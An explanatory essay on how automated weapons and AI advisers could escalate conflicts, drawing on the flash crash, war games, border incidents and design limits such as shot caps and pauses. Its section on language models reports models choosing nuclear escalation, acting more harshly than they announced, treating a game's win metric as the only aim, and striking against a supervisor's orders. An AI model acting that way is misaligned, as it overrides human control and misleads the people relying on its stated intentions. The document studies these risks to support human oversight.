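Slower reports give people more time by lengthening each round, but they also make the exchange harder to stop. If A's computer acts on reports that are three rounds old, A's guns keep firing for three rounds after B's stop. Any battery in B that has not yet received the order to stop will fire back, and the exchange starts again.

Sensor errors can make an exchange of fire grow when it would otherwise shrink. Suppose B uses the cautious rule of 0.8, but A's radar counts 25 per cent too many shells because it sometimes mistakes fragments for shells. A's computer still follows its rule of 1.2, but its guns now fire 1.5 shells for each one B fires. Each round of the exchange therefore multiplies the number of shells by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2, so after ten rounds it has grown about sixfold instead of shrinking by a third.

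If a single false echo makes A's radar count one shell too many every round, B's fire climbs from ten shells towards 24 per round instead of fading away. At 24, A's computer counts 25 shells and fires 30, and B's computer answers with 24 again. The false echo could also start the exchange without the gun crew's mistake. An enemy or a third party might create such echoes on purpose.

Neither army knows the other's rule. A's engineers may have chosen 1.2 after exercises that assumed B would answer with 0.8. B has reason to keep its real rule secret, since an enemy who knew it could provoke a response at will or stay just below the point that triggers one. The rule may also change with the scale of the attack. If B's computer answers small attacks with 0.8 but treats more than 50 shells as the start of an invasion, A would not learn about that threshold from years of minor incidents.

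The model also measures force only by quantity. The Forge draws on the political scientist Richard Smoke, who argued in 1977 that escalation means crossing a limit both sides had recognised, whatever the size of the attack. A computer that counts shells would respond more mildly to a single shell on a parliament building, which crosses such a limit, than to a hundred on an empty riverbank, which may not. B's leaders might then abandon the rule and order a much larger response.

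### The flash crash of 2010

The phrase "flash war" alludes to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and share trading.

At 2.32 p.m. in New York, on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

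High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, at first bought many of the contracts. These firms avoid holding much for long, so their programs soon resold the contracts, often to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program, which tied its sales to volume, sold faster even though the market had not yet absorbed its earlier sales.

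By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The exchange's computer then halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and was almost back to its earlier level by 3.08 p.m. But the disturbance had spread to individual shares and funds, and investors had made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2.40 p.m.

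No program had to malfunction for this to happen. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined E-mini trades from that day and the three days before. It found that high-frequency firms' trading pattern did not change as prices fell, and the same pattern had caused no crash on the earlier days. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

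Researchers still dispute what caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a study suggesting that the normal link between the price of E-minis and that of a fund tracking the same shares broke down. The data company Nanex doubted that the large seller had pushed the price down in the way the regulators described. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with misleading other traders, including on the day of the crash, by placing automated orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, though how much he contributed to the crash is unclear. All these accounts involve programs reacting to other programs' orders.

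The crash is good evidence that separately designed programs can interact badly even when each does what its owner intended. An army could test its automated response against every recorded incident and still not learn how it will behave when it interacts with a rival's system under strain.

### Where the comparison fails

All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, whose computer halted it when a chain of automatic orders would have moved the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could change or cancel their orders, but nobody could buy or sell. The stock exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Two opposing armies have no comparable authority that can halt both of them, and the damage from a shell cannot be reversed. They would need to agree beforehand on military equivalents of a trading halt.

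A falling price also attracts buyers who can profit by stopping the fall, whereas nobody can profit in the same way by intervening in an artillery exchange.

In other respects, war is safer than trading because it is slower. A shell takes roughly half a minute to fly ten kilometres, so a round on the river could not take much less than a minute, even with a perfect computer. Ships and aircraft usually need longer. Ammunition also runs out, because a gun can fire a shell only once, whereas traders can sell the same contract many times in a minute. If A has 200 shells near the river, it runs out in the seventh round, and more distant units would have to join in, which normally requires an order from a person.

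These limits protect better against a long exchange than a short one. The two sides have already fired about 350 shells by the end of the sixth round, enough to kill many people. A commander who is running out of ammunition might also want to use heavier weapons before he loses them, which would add to the pressure to strike first.

In the 1930s the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson built limits of this kind into a model of arms races. In his equations each government buys more weapons in response to its rival's, but cost and fatigue hold it back. The race escalates without limit only if the reactions outweigh that restraint. An artillery exchange has similar limits, though soldiers may die before those limits take effect.

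### RAND's war game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a war game in which people had to manage autonomous forces during a crisis. Wong explained in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that in the scenario China was the dominant regional power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

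In the wargame, the first human deaths changed the course of play, contrary to earlier speculation that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The machines escalated in ways that players could not manage, and the researchers concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The effect of the deaths fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that losing only a machine provokes less retaliation than losing people.

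To signal resolve and commitment, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This signal is dangerous because it also changes what the weapons do. A player who switches ships to automatic fire to look determined gives up a chance to hold back, but the opponent cannot see the switch and may notice only that the ships react faster.

The researchers concluded from the game that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed forces may not look like a weaker commitment to allies. If so, an enemy might welcome the replacement of troops with drones more than an ally would mind it.

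RAND's researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signs that the other side wants to calm things down. On the river, B's commander might order a token reply of two shells to show that he wants to stop. A human opponent could recognise the gesture, but A's computer would detect an attack and fire two or three shells back. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, which also discusses the game, argues that planners must now consider how machines deter people and one another, as well as how people deter machines.

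The game cannot show how likely any of this is. RAND calls the work exploratory and recommends games with further scenarios. The weapons were imaginary, so people had to decide how the weapons would behave, and their assumptions about speed could have shaped the result. Different players might also have reacted differently to the first deaths. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020), by a co-author of the study, argues that such weapons are likely to raise significant risks of escalation between the United States and Russia, but it does not provide a second test.

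A later game adds little independent support. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, on American and Chinese fleets of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. The participating experts thought the United States should lead on rules to prevent collisions, even if China did not agree. The CNAS (2024) report mainly proposes measures against such incidents, and it cites earlier analysts for risks such as brittle algorithms, which fail in situations their designers did not foresee. The exercise shows that specialists take the danger seriously, but it did not measure how often machines would escalate.

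### When a malfunction looks like an order

The gun crew's mistake on the river is easy to explain if anyone asks. A government may struggle to convince its rival that a weapon malfunctioned, because a deliberate attacker would make the same claim. Proving a software fault could mean revealing flight records or code that would be valuable to an enemy.

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, while Russia was attacking Ukraine with more than 400 drones, around 20 drones crossed into Poland. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down several, and nobody was killed. Poland asked to consult its NATO allies. Its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the country was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War.

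Russia said it had not planned to attack targets in Poland, and Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. President Trump suggested the incursion might have been a mistake, but Tusk publicly rejected that explanation. Radosław Sikorski, the Polish foreign minister, said he could believe that one or two drones had strayed, but not 19 in one night.

Sikorski's argument is strong if drones go astray independently. If each of 400 drones has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, four will stray on average, and the chance that 19 or more do is well below one in a million. But jamming or a wrong setting can misdirect many drones at once, so investigators cannot tell from the number alone whether the drones shared a fault or were following an order. They can learn more from the wreckage, such as the route stored in a drone's memory, but they need time to find and examine it.

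NATO announced two days later that it would send more aircraft and other forces to its eastern flank, and it did not attack Russia. The allies did not have to decide whether the intrusion was deliberate before they strengthened their defences. An automated system that counted intruders and struck their launch sites would have attacked whether a fault or an order had caused the intrusion.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, had faced a similar problem three years earlier. On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. India took two days to acknowledge publicly that it had launched the missile by accident. It first blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. The missile carried no warhead and came alone in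 a quiet period, so Pakistan had reason to doubt that it was an attack. Pakistan might have taken the same flight for an attack if it had come during a border battle.

The Forge describes a case with a worse outcome, the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. It argues that Azerbaijani drone crews struck civilian areas by mistake, partly because a drone's camera shows only a small part of the scene and partly because the crews had too much data to process. Both sides then attacked towns. But people flew these drones and ordered the reprisals, and outsiders can rarely tell which strikes on a town were errors, so the case is better evidence that harm to civilians leads to revenge than that machine errors spread a war.

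### Automated cyber responses

Distance and limited ammunition do little to slow an exchange of cyberattacks. Most automated cyber responses are defensive, such as blocking an address or disconnecting an infected machine, and have little effect outside the defender's own network. A program that strikes back is riskier because attackers often work through computers they have hijacked elsewhere. The counterattack could hit a hospital in a third country, whose government would know only that someone had attacked the hospital.

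In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked American surveillance files, told *Wired* about MonsterMind, a National Security Agency program. He said it would block attacks automatically and could also fire back, and he warned that it could hit the wrong country. The US government has not confirmed his account. An effective counterattack usually requires a weakness that someone has already found in the target network, so a program could not simply answer each attack with one 1.2 times as strong.

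### The sceptical case

Historians have documented no war that began because two automated systems responded to each other. Sceptics can explain this by pointing out that armed forces have mostly given automatic fire to defences such as Phalanx, which destroy an incoming missile but do not attack the ship or battery that launched it. In the model, such a defence does not increase *a*. Commanders also generally keep attacks on the other side's territory under human authority, and Horowitz expects leaders to want this.

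The incidents in Poland and Pakistan support the sceptics. In both, one or more weapons crossed a border in unclear circumstances, and people with time to think chose a limited response. They show that an error need not lead to war when people decide how to respond, but they provide no evidence about what happens when software makes that decision.

The absence of flash wars is also weak evidence that they are unlikely, because two automated offensive systems have rarely, if ever, faced each other. If they had done so 300 times without a war, and the encounters were independent and alike, we could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of war in each encounter was below about 1 per cent. With ten peaceful encounters, the same method would only show that the chance was below about 26 per cent, and with none it would set no upper limit.

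No proxy conflict during the Cold War turned into a war between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute this to successful, and sometimes barely successful, management of a high risk. Leaders could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide and recognised one another's nuclear red lines. Patrons could also keep some distance from the actions of the forces they backed. If automation shortens the time for decisions, the Cold War record becomes a poorer guide to the risk of escalation.

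The absence of wars does not by itself show that human involvement prevented them, since the record could look the same if the risk had always been low. However, near misses such as the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that people had to intervene at least a few times.

The outcome on the river would also depend on second-strike capability, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats as more fundamental than the software. Two nuclear-armed governments that are sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack can risk stopping the guns to find out what happened, but governments that are unsure may take the same shelling for the start of a larger attack.

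The sceptical case is weakest in assuming that commanders will keep to peacetime rules in a crisis. Human authority over attacks is a policy that officers can change quickly if the weapons already have an automatic setting. In RAND's game, players changed that setting during the conflict to show how determined they were.

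## How language models choose in simulated crises

The players in RAND's game had to imagine how autonomous weapons would behave. Researchers can now have a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lead a country through an invented crisis. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Unlike the artillery computers on the river, it has no written rule for answering an attack, so researchers have to run it many times to learn how it tends to respond.

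The American armed forces are already buying language models as planning aids, under contracts that Drinkall lists. In 2024 Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama 3 to propose courses of action and help with strategic planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon chose a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft for Thunderforge, a system meant to draft plans and orders for American forces in the Pacific and Europe and to test alternatives in automated war games. The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that summer. Thunderforge keeps a person in the loop, but if its model tends to suggest threats, more of the options the commander sees will involve making threats.

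### How a simulated crisis works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation that many later studies refer to. Eight copies of the same model each govern a nation named after a colour. Each nation has a short history and goals, loosely based on a real country, and some of these goals conflict.

A simulation lasts 14 days, and each turn represents one day. Every copy writes private reasoning, then chooses up to three actions from a menu of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. It can also send messages. A second language model, the "world model", describes the consequences, and the copies read this description before the next turn. The instructions say that the actions will have real consequences and do not mention a simulation.

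The researchers then score each action, giving −2 for de-escalation, 0 for a neutral act, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation that postures once, escalates once without violence and de-escalates once in a day scores 4 + 12 − 2, or 14. The day's escalation score is the average over the eight nations. The weights are a judgement, since nobody can show that one nuclear strike equals 15 acts of posturing, so the score is better for comparing models in the same simulation than for measuring how dangerous any of them is.

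### The models of 2023

Rivera and colleagues tested five models in three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations. Every model escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 simulated days. Military capacity rose under all five, even though they could choose to disarm. In some runs the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have let them predict these jumps.

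The models still differed greatly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 used no nuclear weapons in any scenario. With GPT-3.5, nuclear strikes made up 0.2 per cent of all actions in the scenario without an initial conflict. Because the eight nations together took almost 600 actions per simulation, this amounted to an average of 1.2 nuclear strikes in two simulated weeks.

The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not gone through the extra training in following instructions and avoiding harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear. The explanation it generated for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." Developers do not normally sell models in this state, but the contrast with the other four suggests that the training can greatly reduce the use of nuclear weapons in such a game.

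Drinkall later used a similar design to count attacks on civilian targets in 90 simulations with three newer models. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.5 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9. A military's choice of model therefore affects how readily its software proposes illegal targets.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in the same game, which neither study above did. In it, 107 national security experts played in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulated teams in the same crisis, which offered no nuclear options. The simulated teams broadly agreed with the human ones, but their responses could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths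 made no significant difference, which suggests that models may not reliably predict how a particular foreign leader will act.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer and more detailed game. Payne, a researcher at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

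The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads, and the other had a larger army and a leader whom the instructions described as unpredictable. The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had decided.

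A program then shifted the balance of territory, generally towards the side that had taken the harsher action, and a lead of five points won the game. At the nuclear steps there was also a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with a more severe one, up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

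The table shows how often each model reached three levels. Each has 14 appearances, because its game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may overstate how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because two of the steps above that level are only threats, which a model could choose without having fired anything. The last column also includes outcomes that the models did not choose. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but the accident rule raised two of its choices to that level: a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of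 a scenario in which it had been told to expect a nuclear attack.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear steps, and after 14 or 18 per cent of those at the tactical level or higher, depending on which of Payne's counts one uses. No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession. The mildest step they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

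How far a crisis escalated depended heavily on which models played each other. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Once a crisis was serious, Claude often went further than it had announced, so an opponent who believed its announcements would have underestimated its next move.

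### Deadlines and the wording of a crisis

Payne's most striking result is that GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level more often in games with an announced deadline. Without one, it reached that level in one of six appearances and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six. The difference is probably not due to chance, since distributing the nine cases at random among the 14 appearances would produce a split this uneven only about three times in 1,000.

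The deadline may not be the whole cause, because those games also used different scenarios. One included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and another included the statement that all options must be considered when the alternative is annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it. He mentions earlier rounds without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 held back even when told that survival required striking first. That supports his explanation, but he gives no figures for those rounds. A cleaner test would be to play each scenario many times with and without the deadline.

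Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested wording in this cleaner way in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, though with single questions instead of whole games. They come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and from Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells models to the Pentagon. They published their questions and the models' answers, so others can check the work.

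Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about building, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences to the text. They collected about 380,000 answers by putting each question five times to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and ERNIE 4.5. In questions about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

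Some versions of a question added two sentences, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Wording that adds pressure can therefore make GPT-5.2 more likely to recommend nuclear options in an otherwise identical scenario, but the effect is far smaller than the reversal in Payne's games.

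### Threats, countries and repeated questions

Across all wordings, the share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, and Claude never did. But Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers. The developer's country doesn't explain the differences, since GLM, DeepSeek and ERNIE are all Chinese but fall at both ends of the range.

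The country being advised affected the recommendations more than the added sentences did. Across all models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of recommendations to North Korea, 20 per cent to Pakistan and 10 per cent to the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real policy. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and some of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences a bias. But if the same pattern appears in a model's forecasts, American staff who ask it what North Korea will do next may get an exaggerated estimate of the risk of attack, and such estimates push governments towards striking first.

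The models also gave different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An officer who asks it five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and can then present it as the computer's advice. A consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

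A model's record on escalation is a poor predictor of its advice on other nuclear questions. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate in about 70 per cent of answers on arms control, while all eight models advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99 per cent of the time.

### Counting games and counting answers

Much of the gap between nuclear use in up to 95 per cent of games and in less than 2 per cent of answers comes from what the researchers counted. A game has many turns, and a single choice at the tactical level or higher is enough to put it in the 95 per cent. One of Payne's appendices lists 28 such choices before the last turn of a game, out of roughly 650 choices. Even if both sides had gone that far in the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of choices.

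Repetition explains only part of the difference. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of decisions and each decision were independent, it would use them at least once in 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, the average length in Payne's study. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 64 per cent of games. The rest probably comes from the scenarios, the rules and the way a crisis builds up over several turns.

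Those rules favoured escalation because the harsher action usually gained territory, the models could see the result after each turn, and conceding brought no reward. Payne finds the absence of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate. The simpler explanation is that conceding was a bad move in this game. In a real crisis, a concession can bring something in return. In 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in exchange for a US promise not to invade the island and a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey.

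A fixed set of answers can also distort the benchmark's results. On arms control questions, the models could only cooperate or refuse. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. The original options had made the models look less cooperative than they were. On escalation questions, they chose the extra option in only 12 of 64 answers, so the original options seem to have fitted those questions better.

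### Whether a model knows it is playing

Language models have learned from many texts about games and strategy, and may act differently if a crisis reads like one of them. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by not mentioning a simulation, but country names like Red and Purple strongly suggest one. The setting was even more obviously a game in Payne's study, where GPT-5.2 wrote before ordering several tactical strikes that "endgame logic dominates" and that it was losing on "the only victory metric". Real leaders do not know that a conflict will end on turn 20, and they have to govern whatever is left afterward.

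This weakens the studies as forecasts of what a model would advise in a real war. They are still relevant, because a planning system like Thunderforge would also give a model an artificial war game with a goal and a list of options. A model that treats winning the exercise as the only aim could recommend plans that no government should follow.

Payne's label for Gemini, "The Madman", has a related problem. The instructions for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, dramatic and cunning, and Gemini repeated this description almost word for word in its private reasoning. Some of its erratic play may have come from following this role. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, which suggests that the role was not the only cause.

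Models do not always follow instructions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise experiments by Xu and colleagues on 12 models in simulated settings. Some models carried out nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this. A change that should hardly matter can also make a model more restrained. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

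### Which people to compare them with

Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his simulations remarkably high by historical standards, as no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But history is a poor comparison for a game with no victims and a rule that rewards harsh moves. People might also use nuclear weapons more readily in such a game than in life. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that war games played by language models provide data on the models, not on the human behaviour behind real conflicts. The same outlet notes that human war games are also flawed, because they push players towards action and the players' backgrounds influence the results.

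Abstraction may also make human players more likely to escalate. Rivera and colleagues cite research on war games from before language models, in which heavy use of computers made nuclear use more likely. One proposed reason is that players feel the weight of a decision less when a computer reduces it to numbers. If so, the design of the game may explain part of language models' apparent indifference to nuclear war.

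A fair comparison would have people and models play the same game under the same rules, as Lamparth and colleagues did. Even then, the choice of people matters because military planners, diplomats and members of the public may react differently. No experiment can recreate the fear that Kennedy and Khrushchev felt in 1962. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison group because experts disagree so sharply that the researchers would have needed a wide range of them. Their results can therefore show that GLM recommends nuclear threats more often than ERNIE, but not whether either model does so more often than a general would.

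No one seems to have published a replication of Payne's games. GPT-5.2 is the only model version used in both the games and the benchmark. The results may not apply to models released since. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models and GPT-4 among the least, even though the same developer released them within months of each other.

### From a recommendation to an order

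In the games, the model's choice takes effect at once, while in a headquarters an officer would normally read it first. The officer might reject every nuclear option, or might accept a bad recommendation because of automation bias. None of these studies measured how people respond to a model's advice. A military system would also have its own instructions and documents, which could make the same model more cautious or more aggressive.

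Whether a model makes escalation more likely depends on what officials would have done without it. Suppose officials follow a model's advice half the time and otherwise decide for themselves, and the model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of crises. If officials alone would make such a threat in 5 per cent of crises, the combined rate rises to 12.5 per cent. If they would make one in 30 per cent, the combined rate falls to 25 per cent. The benchmark measures how often the model recommends a threat, but researchers would need to observe officials working with and without a model to learn how often they follow its advice and what they would do on their own.

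## Rules and technical limits that keep time for human decisions

An officer who doubts a radar warning, a list of targets or a language model's advice can correct a mistake only if there is time before the weapons fire. Engineers can build delays and limits into the weapons to provide that time, and governments can require them by law or treaty. These measures all have drawbacks, usually a slower response or less protection against an enemy who acts without delay.

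### Limits on area, duration, targets and shots

A commander can reduce the risk that a weapon searching for its own targets will meet unforeseen objects by limiting where it searches, for how long and for what. The drone in an earlier example examined 50 civilian vehicles and had about a 5 per cent chance of mistaking at least one for a military vehicle. Suppose it searched a square of ten by ten kilometres for two hours. If the commander limits it to five by five kilometres and one hour, and the number of vehicles falls in proportion to both area and time, it examines about six vehicles and the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.6 per cent. But more real targets escape, because a missile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour crosses the smaller square in under eight minutes.

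A geographical limit works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately, and jamming can cause errors of kilometres. A timer is harder to defeat because it needs no outside signal. A limit on target types depends on how the software defines each type. The Patriot battery in Kuwait that shot down a British jet in 2003 had applied its criteria for missiles correctly, but the criteria were broad enough to include the jet.

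A cap on the number of shots limits the damage even from mistakes nobody has thought of. In the artillery exchange across the river, A's computer fired 1.2 shells for every shell it detected and B's fired 1.1. If A's computer can fire only 50 shells until an officer releases more, B's computer answers them with 55. The exchange ends after about 115 shells, including the ten that B fired by mistake, instead of reaching 1,200 after ten rounds. A's cap works even if B has no cap and doesn't know about A's.

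However, an enemy who learns the cap can provoke A's guns into firing until they reach it, and then attack. A salvo of 20 missiles could also sink a ship that is capped at ten interceptors. Caps are therefore better suited to weapons that strike the other side's territory than to weapons that only intercept.

### Stopping a weapon after launch

A stop command lets an operator call off an attack after launch, for example if officers discover that a warning was false or a bus pulls up beside the target. The operator sends a coded message, and the weapon checks that the code is genuine, breaks off and flies home or disarms itself. This fails if nobody notices the problem in time or if the message does not arrive. If 95 per cent of 300 drones receive it, the other 15 continue the attack.

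Designers have to decide beforehand what a drone does when it loses contact. If it turns back, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and if it carries on, nobody can stop it. One compromise is to give drones permission to attack that expires unless it is renewed, for example by a new coded message every ten minutes. Officers could then stop a group of 300 drones within ten minutes by sending no more codes, even if 15 of them had lost contact. An enemy could also stop them by jamming the link for longer than ten minutes. A longer permission would make jamming less effective, but officers would have to wait longer for the last drone to stop.

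The US Air Force used a similar rule for its nuclear bombers from the late 1950s. After a warning, the bombers could take off and fly towards the Soviet Union, but they had to turn back at a set point unless the crews received a coded order to continue. This let commanders save the aircraft from a surprise attack without starting a war over a false alarm. Nuclear missiles cannot be recalled after launch. Operational American missiles, unlike test missiles, do not carry a device that can destroy them in flight, partly because an enemy who obtained the code could trigger it.

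### Sensors that fail separately

Independent sensors guard against false data and wrong labels. For example, three sensors might each detect 95 per cent of real attacks and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless objects, with independent errors. If two particular sensors must agree, the false alarm rate falls to 0.01 per cent, but the system misses almost 10 per cent of attacks. If agreement between any two of the three is enough, it misses only 0.7 per cent, and the false alarm rate is 0.03 per cent.

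The third sensor costs money, and waiting for a second report takes time. The added sensor can also make a unit easier to find, since a radar that transmits reveals its position to weapons such as the Harpy. The calculation fails if the sensors share a computer or database, or can be fooled by the same decoy.

A bill in the US House of Representatives would require commanders for five years to verify every AI-generated target with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Missile defences would be exempt, which is sensible because a crew with 40 seconds has no time to check another source.

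The requirement may not prevent the most important failure. If the unnamed officials who described the Minab strike are right, the school was on the list because of an outdated entry in a database that people maintained. That database would presumably count as a non-AI source. A stricter rule would require a recent source, such as an image taken that day.

### Pauses before a response widens

A compulsory pause slows an exchange that is growing faster than people can understand it. On the river, with one round a minute, the force grew about 64-fold in the 15 minutes an officer needed to stop the guns. If A's computer has to wait 14 minutes before each reply, one round takes 15 minutes and the force grows by only a third in that time. Like a cap, the pause works even if only one side adopts it.

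It also defeats much of the purpose of firing back. Modern gun crews can fire and drive away within a few minutes, so A's shells would land on an empty field, and A's soldiers would remain under fire in the meantime. A narrower rule would let the computer return fire on the same guns at once with the same kind of weapon, and would lock the system only when a reply would hit a new area, use a heavier weapon or exceed the cap.

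The best evidence on compulsory pauses comes from stock markets. After the flash crash, American regulators tightened the rules for halting trading. In March 2020 the exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days of steep losses, and trading then resumed in an orderly way. But the rules China introduced in January 2016 worked less well. They halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall, and investors who expected a halt appear to have rushed to sell before it came. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rules.

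A commander who expects a lock after 50 shells might likewise fire all 50 quickly or open with a heavier attack. He will also want to override the lock when his own troops are dying. If he can do that with a keystroke, he can end the pause whenever he loses patience. Requiring an order from headquarters makes the pause harder to end, but he may be unable to reach anyone while the enemy is attacking his communications.

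### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main American rule on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. Operators must have a display they can understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off. The armed services must also test each weapon against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes to its software.

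Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised defences, such as Phalanx, that protect crewed ships, bases or deployed drones from incoming weapons. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive does not set a minimum decision time or require independent sensors, a pause, or a radio link to the weapon throughout its flight. It sets designers the goal of reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure. It also does not ban any particular weapon. Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters this in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense.

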